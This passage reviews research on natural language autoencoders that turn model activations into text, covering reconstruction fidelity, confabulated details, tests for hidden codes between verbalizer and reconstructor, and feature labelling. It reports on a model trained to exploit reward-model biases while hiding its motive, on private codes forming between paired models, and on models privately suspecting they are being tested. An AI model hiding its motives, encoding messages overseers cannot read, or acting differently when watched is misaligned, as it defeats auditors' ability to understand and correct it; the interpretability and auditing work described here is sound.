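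In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE kept rising, so FVE alone didn't show the problem. These runs are evidence that reconstruction doesn't need English. They are weaker evidence that training makes good English worse, because verbalizers without a warm start tended to write badly from the beginning.

The final runs had a warm start and a KL penalty, but their writing still got steadily worse. This doesn't surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because they never rewarded good writing. The text usually remained understandable. For example, one explanation of an activation from a rhyming couplet contains the invented line "He picked up the carrot, it's what he'd eat it". The grammar is wrong, but a person can still tell that the activation has something to do with eating a carrot.

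Some of this decline was apparently avoidable. The reward in the main runs was the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error. The researchers had added the logarithm because a few activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, were much longer than the rest and produced huge errors. They later scaled all activations to the same length, so the logarithm was no longer needed for this. When they removed it in informal experiments, training was slower and results on tests involving a model's written reasoning were slightly lower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE.

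This comparison holds fidelity constant. If two training methods reach the same FVE and one produces much better-written explanations, then reaching that FVE doesn't require the worse writing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't say why the logarithm had this effect. It may have weakened the KL penalty. With the logarithm, halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Without it, the second improvement raises the reward only a quarter as much as the first. The logarithm therefore strengthens the incentive to improve reconstructions that are already good, even if the style gets somewhat worse. Algorithms that rescale the rewards within each group would remove part of this added incentive.

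### Testing for hidden codes

Readable text can still carry a hidden code, for example in the choice between synonyms or in the order of the snippets. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations without changing their plain meaning, then measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

| Change to the explanation | What it would destroy | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
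| Paraphrasing | A code in the choice of words | Small drop |
| Shuffling the snippets | A code in their order | Small drop |
| Translating into French | A code in English words or spellings | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | A code, but also contradictory claims | Large drop |
| Summarising in two or three sentences | A code, but also most of the detail | Large drop |

Suppose the original explanations give an FVE of 0.70 and half of that depends on a code in the choice of synonyms. A paraphrase would scramble the code and cut the FVE to about 0.35, or lower if the new words misled the reconstructor. A small drop therefore suggests that most of the FVE comes from the plain meaning. Some drop is likely even without a code, because paraphrases lose a little detail and the reconstructor learned from text in the verbalizer's style. If a code were slowly developing, one would also expect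 the drop to grow over training, and it didn't for the three changes that preserve meaning.

Summarising is a weaker test because it removes ordinary information along with any code. If an explanation mentions a rabbit, a carrot, a joke and a line break, and the summary keeps only the rabbit and the joke, the reconstruction will get worse even if every word had its ordinary meaning. The large drops are therefore not clear evidence of a code, a point Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also make.

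I find the result for coherence harder to dismiss, because the gap may have grown late in training and the rewriting specifically removed contradictions. An explanation that contains both "five apples" and "ten apples" looks like a mistake to a person, but the reconstructor might use it as a sign that the activation represents an uncertain number. If so, contradictions would carry information that most readers wouldn't recognise. This would resemble the pragmatic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues found.

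The tests could also miss a code in which the two models had swapped whole meanings, so that "Hebrew text" stood for the number 54. The reconstructor is a language model that treats similar phrases similarly, so it might also decode the paraphrase "writing in Hebrew" and the French "texte en hébreu" as 54, and the FVE would hardly change. A code that used names or numbers might survive too, because paraphrasing and translation tend to preserve them. Ruling out such swaps requires someone outside the pair to use the explanations in their ordinary sense.

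### Editing an explanation to change the model's output

The frozen target model is outside the pair, because it never learned anything from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning the rhyme. To test this, they edited the explanation and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model:

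1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added this difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line, with a chosen strength.

When the method was applied strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and mostly wrote "mouse" or "house" instead, about equally often. The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

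This is good evidence against swapped meanings, at least for these words. If "mouse" had been a private word for something else, the edit would have pushed the target model towards that other thing.

The second experiment edited a word that didn't appear in the answer. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the resulting difference at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. However, the original behaviour was fragile and appeared not to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

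### Tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations become more informative, using five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain. A grader read the explanation and tried to recover that information, such as a user's gender or occupation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes another task, in which the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. Some transcripts mark the correct answers and others mark wrong ones, and the explanation should reveal which kind the model read.

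Scores improved over training on all five tasks for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On the classification task, the score for Opus 4.6's explanations rose from 83% to 86%, which removed less than a fifth of the errors, while FVE typically about doubled during the same stage of training. So the warm start had already produced most of the useful content for this task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the chosen activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

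Across models, a higher FVE also didn't mean better explanations. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tasks. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

The tasks can measure whether an NLA improves during training, but not whether it is needed, because a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of them. The graders were separate from the NLA's two models and read the explanations as ordinary English, so the rising scores are evidence against the idea that the two models had swapped the meanings of words.

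The explanations mostly agreed with SAE features that were active on the same tokens. Agreement is hard to measure because the explanations are often more specific than the features. If a feature for Korean history is active and the explanation names a particular king, the feature is evidence for the topic but not for the king. NLA explanations often contain confabulated details of this kind, and checking for agreement with broad features would rarely reveal them.

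Another experiment suggests that the reinforcement learning adds less than the FVE implies. The researchers took verbalizers from different points in training and trained each to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. All of them did better than a model with no practice describing activations. But a verbalizer taken straight after the warm start sometimes beat those with more training. Teaching a model only to repeat the tokens before the activation takes less compute, and it was often competitive.

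### Repeating the input

An explanation can also reconstruct an activation well by copying the text that produced it. The copy would be fluent and predictive, but an auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion and observed it to some extent. Their explanations sometimes quoted whole sentences from the input, but quotations didn't dominate.

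They argue that explanations can't copy the training texts in full, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the texts are longer. I think this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the verbalizer doesn't need to copy everything. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 for the layer of Qwen3-8B that the paper studied.

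The same work also trained an NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, and its explanations shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. It did about as well as the ordinary version on the auditing tasks, and better on one, so the copying didn't seem to do much harm. But a large part of a high FVE can come from repeating words that the auditor already had.

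Paraphrasing wouldn't detect this problem. A paraphrased quotation still conveys most of what the original text did, so the reconstruction would suffer little.

### What auditors found with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why it did so.

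An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's plain-language research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In typical successes, the NLA's explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases.

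The auditor could use these explanations because the words in them had their ordinary meanings. But the researchers had built the verbalizer from the misaligned model, so its weights already held some information about the invented study. The verbalizer may have identified the situation from the activation and filled in the phrase from its weights, in which case the activation might have contained much less than the explanation did. Such an explanation could still give an auditor ideas, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about a particular activation.

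The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. The general idea did appear at an earlier layer, where mentions of it generally increased over training, with a spike halfway through that the researchers can't explain.

NLAs also suggested that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than it says in its answers. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users who had agreed to the use of their data. The rate stayed the same or fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it.

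Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that this doesn't show the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would change in the same way. The researchers also count a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled explanations does, so the rates aren't probabilities, and sampling more tokens could only raise them.

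### An earlier version of the method

Chalnev independently developed a similar method and published it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* in March 2026, two months before Anthropic published its own. His verbalizer describes activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens, and a second model reconstructs the activations from that description. Like Anthropic, he used a warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but two differences in his method probably affected the descriptions.

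Chalnev predicts that reconstruction training reinforces whatever kind of text the verbalizer starts with, and two results fit this. His warm start included predicting the tokens around an activation, and his verbalizer then mostly guessed what the text said. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. Anthropic's warm start used Claude's summaries, and its verbalizers kept the summaries' short paragraphs and topic headings to the end of training.

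The KL penalties also used different references. Chalnev's was the original model without any activation, so an unexpected detail was penalized equally whether it was right or wrong. Anthropic's is the warm-started verbalizer, which receives the activation. If an activation clearly indicates something unusual, this reference should already give it a fairly high probability, so the penalty for mentioning it should be smaller.

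Chalnev measured reconstruction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. His average was about 0.8. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, vectors of length 1 allow a simple conversion:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cosine)

A cosine of 0.8 is therefore a squared error of 0.4. The FVE is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. That average can't be more than 1 for vectors of this length, so the FVE is at most 0.6. If the average is 0.5, because most activations point in similar directions, the FVE is only 0.2.

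When Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their text descriptions, 95.7% of the results were closer to the right activation than to any of the other 999, so the descriptions did usually identify their activations. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, so "Sarah gives away marbles" could be enough if no other text in the pool is about a woman handing out countable objects.

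For a harder test, Chalnev compared two ways to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The other was GPT-5, which answered from the description and some information about which words the reconstructor had relied on. The table shows the share of correct answers for activations at the last token.

| Question | Probe | Description |
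|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in this biography a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is this news about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language identification | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe scored higher every time, so the activations contained information that the descriptions lost. The loss was small for broad topics and large for properties that the verbalizer was unlikely to mention. The verbalizer's score on languages was no better than guessing at first, but it rose to 78.5% after training on multilingual text. Much of that failure therefore came from the training data rather than from the limits of English.

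The same thing happened with arithmetic. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe found the answer's first digit every time. The descriptions never contained the exact answer, even though such numbers are easy to put into words. They contained the right first digit 52% of the time, but this may overstate their accuracy, because the verbalizer tended to write numbers like 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem was.

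Chalnev concludes that the method rewards text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whether or not it describes the activation. He also warns that a verbalizer can do its own reasoning. If it guesses that the input was a sum, it may solve the sum while writing the explanation, and a reader couldn't tell whether the target model had solved it too.

### Using an NLA to label features

In the Neuronpedia post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature instead of a whole activation. For some features of Gemma 3 27B, it wrote passable labels that matched the excerpts on which the feature was most active. They call the trial very unscientific and don't know why it works.

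They also tried the reverse, running an existing label through the reconstructor and comparing the result with the feature's direction. This would be a new fidelity test for labels, but the score was almost always very bad, and they suspect an error in the approach. One likely reason is that the reconstructor has learned to build whole activations from several paragraphs, while a label describes one direction in a few words. A vector built from "Hebrew text" will also contain everything else that the reconstructor has learned to include in a typical activation.

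Comparing the verbalizer's text with the existing label worked somewhat better, especially when the comparison used only the last paragraph of the text. In these NLAs, the last paragraph usually describes the token itself and the earlier paragraphs describe the context, so most of an explanation is irrelevant to a feature that responds to one word.

### Cost

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every activation. A 10,000-token transcript would need about five million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full.

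Two findings could reduce the computation NLAs require. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an NLA loses little FVE when applied to a lightly retrained version of the same model, so researchers needn't train a new NLA each time. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tried explaining the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. This worked well for signs that a model was making something up, which were present throughout the invented passage, but badly for a secret word that the explanations mentioned mostly at a single token.

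### What further optimisation might do

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further optimisation would probably produce text that only the reconstructor can decode, though they haven't seen this in their warm-started runs. They also think copying the input could become a serious problem, and they describe the KL penalty as only partial protection.

The earlier formula for the best explainer under a KL penalty shows one reason for this. If the reconstructor is frozen, the formula fixes how probable each text becomes, and more training can't move the explainer past those probabilities. In an NLA, the reconstructor keeps learning. A strange text that got no reward earlier in training may get a good one once the reconstructor has seen it often enough, and the same penalty may then be too weak to prevent it. Raising the penalty would keep the text closer to Claude's summaries, but those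 reach an FVE of only 0.3 to 0.4.

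## Does better reconstruction make explanations clearer or truer?

Better reconstruction has made explanations more informative, but not clearer or truer. In the experiments so far, the writing got worse as reconstruction improved, and the share of false claims stayed about the same or rose. One verbalizer that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though over 99% of its statements were wrong. A reward that doesn't depend on a single best guess at the activation reduced both problems while losing little information, but most claims still had no support in the text.

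### True themes, false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation, meaning claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and compared them with the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For example, one false claim was that a text about Korean historical records mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real Korean chronicle. Most of the other false claims were also related to their texts in some way.

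The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim also did more damage when the claim was related to the text. The reconstructor can infer from a chronicle's title that the text is about Korean history, even if the text never mentions the chronicle, so a false detail can earn a reward. These differences appeared only on average and were too noisy to identify the false claims in a particular explanation.

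Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes and repeated claims when reading explanations. This works as long as the errors vary from token to token, but a verbalizer with the same bias at every token will repeat its errors too.

### Three separate judges

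In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness, truth and writing separately. They used the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as three judges, each given different material.

| Judge | What it sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The explanation and a question | Whether it can answer questions about the text, pick the true continuation out of ten, or predict whether the model answers, refuses or asks for clarification |
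| Source support | The explanation and the text | Assertion risk, the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
| Writing | The explanation alone | The number of unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages |

The second judge skips claims about what comes next in the text and about the model's hidden computation, since the text can't settle them.

One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", his last name as "Scott Gellell" and his full name as "Tracy Ellzell". The source-support judge counted the invented names as false, and the writing judge counted the contradiction between them as a defect. Two of the invented names share several letters with "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor even though they would mislead a person.

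Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with Anthropic's published settings for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and evaluated them every 100 updates. To check that explanations contained more than the topic, they paired similar texts that give opposite answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" are such a pair for the question of who lent the book. The measure was:

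separation = log [P(right answer | the text's own explanation) / P(right answer | the other text's explanation)]

The two texts in a pair have opposite correct answers, so the average separation over a pair is the average log odds that the judge answers correctly. This average was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. Converted into probabilities, it rose from 65–75% to 77–92%. Explanations became much better at conveying who did what, even though many of their details were wrong.

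### Is the text less true or just worse written?

Over the same training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased. Lek and colleagues combined them in an index:

I = ½ (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

R is the assertion risk, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. Across the checkpoints of each run, the correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

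These correlations are weaker evidence about truth than they seem, because the index mostly reflects writing defects. Late in training, assertion risk (R) had risen by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, while writing defects (D) had roughly doubled or more. In a typical case, R rises from 0.73 to 0.84 and D from 0.7 to 1.6. The index then rises from 1 to about 1.72, and writing defects account for 90% of the increase.

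Two quantities that both rise steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must come with these problems.

Their results therefore conflict less with Anthropic's than they first seem to. Both groups found that the writing got worse. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in its Claude models, while Lek and colleagues found a moderate rise in three much smaller models. The two groups also used different judges and different models to write the warm-start summaries, and they may have distinguished related claims from unsupported ones differently. I don't think we can tell from these two studies whether reconstruction training generally makes explanations less true, but neither group found that it makes explanations truer.

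The level of confabulation is a bigger concern than the trend. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. The utility judge still answered 79–86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time. A judge can often answer correctly if the explanation gets the theme right, so these scores are little evidence that an auditor can trust a particular name or number.

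### Starting from false summaries

Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment on how much the warm start matters. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

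Zhang and Turner call a statement plausible if it is objectively true, such as the statement that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. They avoid the word "true" because it could suggest that the statement matches the model's underlying computation, which nobody can check. Jacovi and Goldberg instead call an explanation plausible if it convinces people. Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, graded the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts and could give partial credit.

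| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible after warm start | Plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

By the end of reconstruction training, the two NLAs had almost the same FVE, but 99.3% of the statements from the one that started with false summaries were still wrong. Training made that NLA's statements only slightly more plausible and the normal NLA's statements much less plausible. This is close to what we would expect from the recoding argument, since the reconstructor can learn to use false statements as long as they vary consistently with the activation.

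Training did remove text that carried no information. In another version, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it didn't help reconstruct any of them, and dropping it freed some of the 150 allowed tokens for useful text. A false statement that varies with the input can still carry information about the activation, so it doesn't waste tokens in the same way.

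The false summaries did contain some correct information, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything it wrote about that word was wrong. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. The correct quotations may therefore account for much of the false summaries' FVE. If so, the reconstructor didn't need to learn an elaborate code of false claims, but a high FVE would be even weaker evidence about the rest of the explanation.

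Results from one small model are enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true statements, but not how often larger models confabulate. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about entities and 24% about details were plausible. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either of their NLAs. Their result for Qwen2.5-7B fits well with that of Lek and colleagues, who found support for only 7.4% of the claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for this model, although the two studies used different judges and texts.

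### What a single best guess misses

The usual reward can also ignore true and useful information. The reconstructor has to return one activation for each explanation, and its best choice depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Let m be this average and u the reconstructor's guess. Both h and u have length 1, so:

1. The squared error for one activation is ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u.
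2. Its average over the activations that fit the explanation is 2 − 2 m·u.
3. This is lowest when u points in the same direction as m, which gives 2 − 2‖m‖.

Two explanations therefore get the same reward if their average activations are equally long, even when one rules out far more activations. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The table adds two explanations to theirs for comparison.

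| Explanation | Directions left | Length of the average | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right and left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right and up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the directions, but only "right or up" earns a reward. Right and left cancel out, so the word "horizontal" doesn't help the reconstructor. If the verbalizer detects only that the activation is horizontal, writing "horizontal" earns no more than writing nothing. Writing "right" would be wrong half the time and give an expected error of 2.

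### How Flow-NLA changes the reward

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b determine how much of the activation is still visible. The reconstructor uses the explanation to work out which part of the copy is noise, and even an explanation like "horizontal" can help.

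Suppose the true direction is right, or (1, 0), and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). Without an explanation, right and up are about equally likely. At the noise level in Lek and colleagues' example, the best estimate is then (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.01.

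A single noise level would be a poor basis for the reward. If the copy is almost clean, the reconstructor can identify the activation without reading the explanation, and if it is all noise, the problem with averages returns. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) from −8 to 8

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities. In training on Qwen, 96% of the variation that ranked one explanation above another came from the middle of the range, between −4 and 4.

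Each cell in the next table lists the ordinary reconstruction result first and the Flow-NLA result second. Behaviour prediction is an F1 score averaged over the three possible responses.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification questions | 79.7% / 80.3% | 84.2% / 83.8% | 77.5% / 78.4% |
| Choosing the continuation | 97.6% / 96.6% | 96.2% / 96.2% | 96.0% / 95.4% |
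| Predicting the model's behaviour | 74.9% / 72.9% | 82.4% / 84.8% | 73.6% / 69.6% |
| Unsupported or contradicted claims | 83.7% / 71.9% | 77.8% / 60.8% | 81.3% / 72.8% |
| Writing defects per explanation | 1.63 / 0.99 | 1.38 / 0.89 | 1.50 / 0.75 |

Flow-NLA had fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects for all three models. It was slightly worse at predicting behaviour for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. That test used only 248 conversations, so differences of two to four points may be due to chance. The new reward preserved most of the useful information and largely prevented the increase in false claims. It didn't remove the false claims present after the warm start, and writing defects still increased, though much less than with the old reward.

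It is unclear why the new reward helped. The problem with averages explains why some true information goes unrewarded, but not why false claims become more common, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording. They also changed how they score explanations, using a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's recent weights instead of its current ones. The verbalizer might therefore gain less reward from exploiting a quirk the reconstructor has only just learned. They say that other differences between the runs also limit how much of the improvement can be attributed to the reward. Training with ordinary reconstruction and the averaged weights would separate the effects of the two changes.

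### The activation or the writer's own knowledge?

Even a true statement may not come from the activation, because the verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if it can be found inside the target model but not by prompting it. The paper tests two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model without training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text.

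The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods and asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary model the text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline answered 68%, LIT 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. Good performance on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method reveals anything beyond the text.

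Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. This two-step method did about as well as LIT in most categories, so a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input and then answering from its own knowledge. In a test where the verbalizer had knowledge that the target model lacked, the verbalizer's answers often reflected that knowledge.

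These experiments didn't include NLAs, which work without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the verbalizer can infer a plausible answer from a question. But an NLA's verbalizer can also fill in facts from its own weights, as it may have done with the invented Oxford study in Anthropic's audit.

### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in explanations from an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The test replaces one claim with a false alternative, such as a different name, and leaves the rest of the explanation unchanged. The claim counts as grounded if the reconstruction gets clearly worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims were grounded, or 4% with the most lenient threshold.

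This share is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that reflect the activation. In a related control, the activation was known to contain a topic, and the test detected it only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims equally often, the real share would still be only around 8%.

The specific facts seem to be mostly absent from the activations. Linear probes recovered them about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. The verbalizer apparently gets the subject from the activation and fills in the details, which would also explain why Anthropic found themes more reliable than details. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words.

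The reconstruction can also depend on false wording. Dingeto trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two models developed private codes, false words that the reconstructor relied on. In one case, the code used a part of the explanation about something the target model hadn't read yet, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

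A second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations exposed these codes. The share of claims in the affected parts that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the new one, while the true claims stayed grounded. This is a stronger test than paraphrasing, which can miss swapped meanings. But the codes appeared in a toy setting, and we don't know how common they are in large NLAs.

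Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims didn't work, because the verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences rather than making more grounded claims. Dingeto's method, RECAP, instead trains the target model to keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. On the small language model Pythia-160M, 44% of the words that a new verbalizer listed as present in the context actually appeared there, compared with 6% without RECAP.

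The method also lets researchers check explanations with a probe. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, about 87% of the usual loss in score disappeared, so the score hardly reflected the errors. A probe on the RECAP model still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model was at chance. This check works only for content that somebody chose before training, so it can't help an auditor find something unexpected.

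### Can explanations predict what would change an answer?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) compares NLAs with SAE features and their labels on a task that requires knowing why a model did something. Its pipeline finds odd behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts and tests possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

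In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Opus could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or the 15 most active SAE features at chosen tokens, each with a machine-written label.

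None of these tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone for either target model. The result held when either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and with other prompts and settings. The tools improved some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped.

The tools usually described both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. A judge found an explicit causal link between the two in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the effective edits. This isn't surprising, since neither reconstruction nor a simulation score requires an explanation to state causes. The transcript is also a hard baseline to beat, because it already contains a lot of evidence. An NLA did help in Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive, where the conversation alone was rarely enough.

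### What carries over to feature labels?

A false detail is easier to detect in a label than in an explanation of a single activation, because a label has to hold for many texts. If the detail leads to wrong predictions on the test texts, the score falls, as with "people's ages" for the "54" feature. A false detail that the reader ignores doesn't affect the score, but Dingeto's test could find such details in labels too. If a label says that a phrase "often indicates anticipation", one can change "anticipation" to "regret" and see whether the predictions get worse.

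A baseline like the one from Li and colleagues could also be applied to labels, by showing the explainer a feature's excerpts without marking which tokens are active. If the resulting labels scored just as well, the scores would mostly reflect the topic of the excerpts rather than what the explainer had learned about the feature.

The simulation score also has the problem with averages. Suppose a feature has the value 5 throughout legal texts, and in medical texts it is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. If a label can't distinguish the two kinds of medical text, the best guess is 5 for both legal and medical texts. Adding that the feature is either 0 or 10 in medical texts is true and useful to a person, but it doesn't improve the score because the best guess is still 5.

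*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applied measures inspired by the NLA work to SAE features, but not to the text of their labels. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Some features were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Fifteen of these together explained only 31% of the activation's variance, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%, so even perfect labels for all fifteen would leave most of the activation undescribed.

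Features that better distinguished a name as the answer from the same name as the distractor tended to affect the model's output less when Munigety removed them. The correlation was −0.56, but with only ten features it could easily be due to chance. A rank correlation, which gives two extreme values less weight, is weaker, at about −0.41. However, the least selective feature had one of the smallest effects.

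When the sentences were reworded, the features stayed strongly active for the same names, so a label like "Mary is the recipient" would have predicted their activations about as well as before. But removing a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 for the original wording. A label can therefore still predict a feature's activations on new kinds of text while becoming a worse guide to how the feature affects the model's output.
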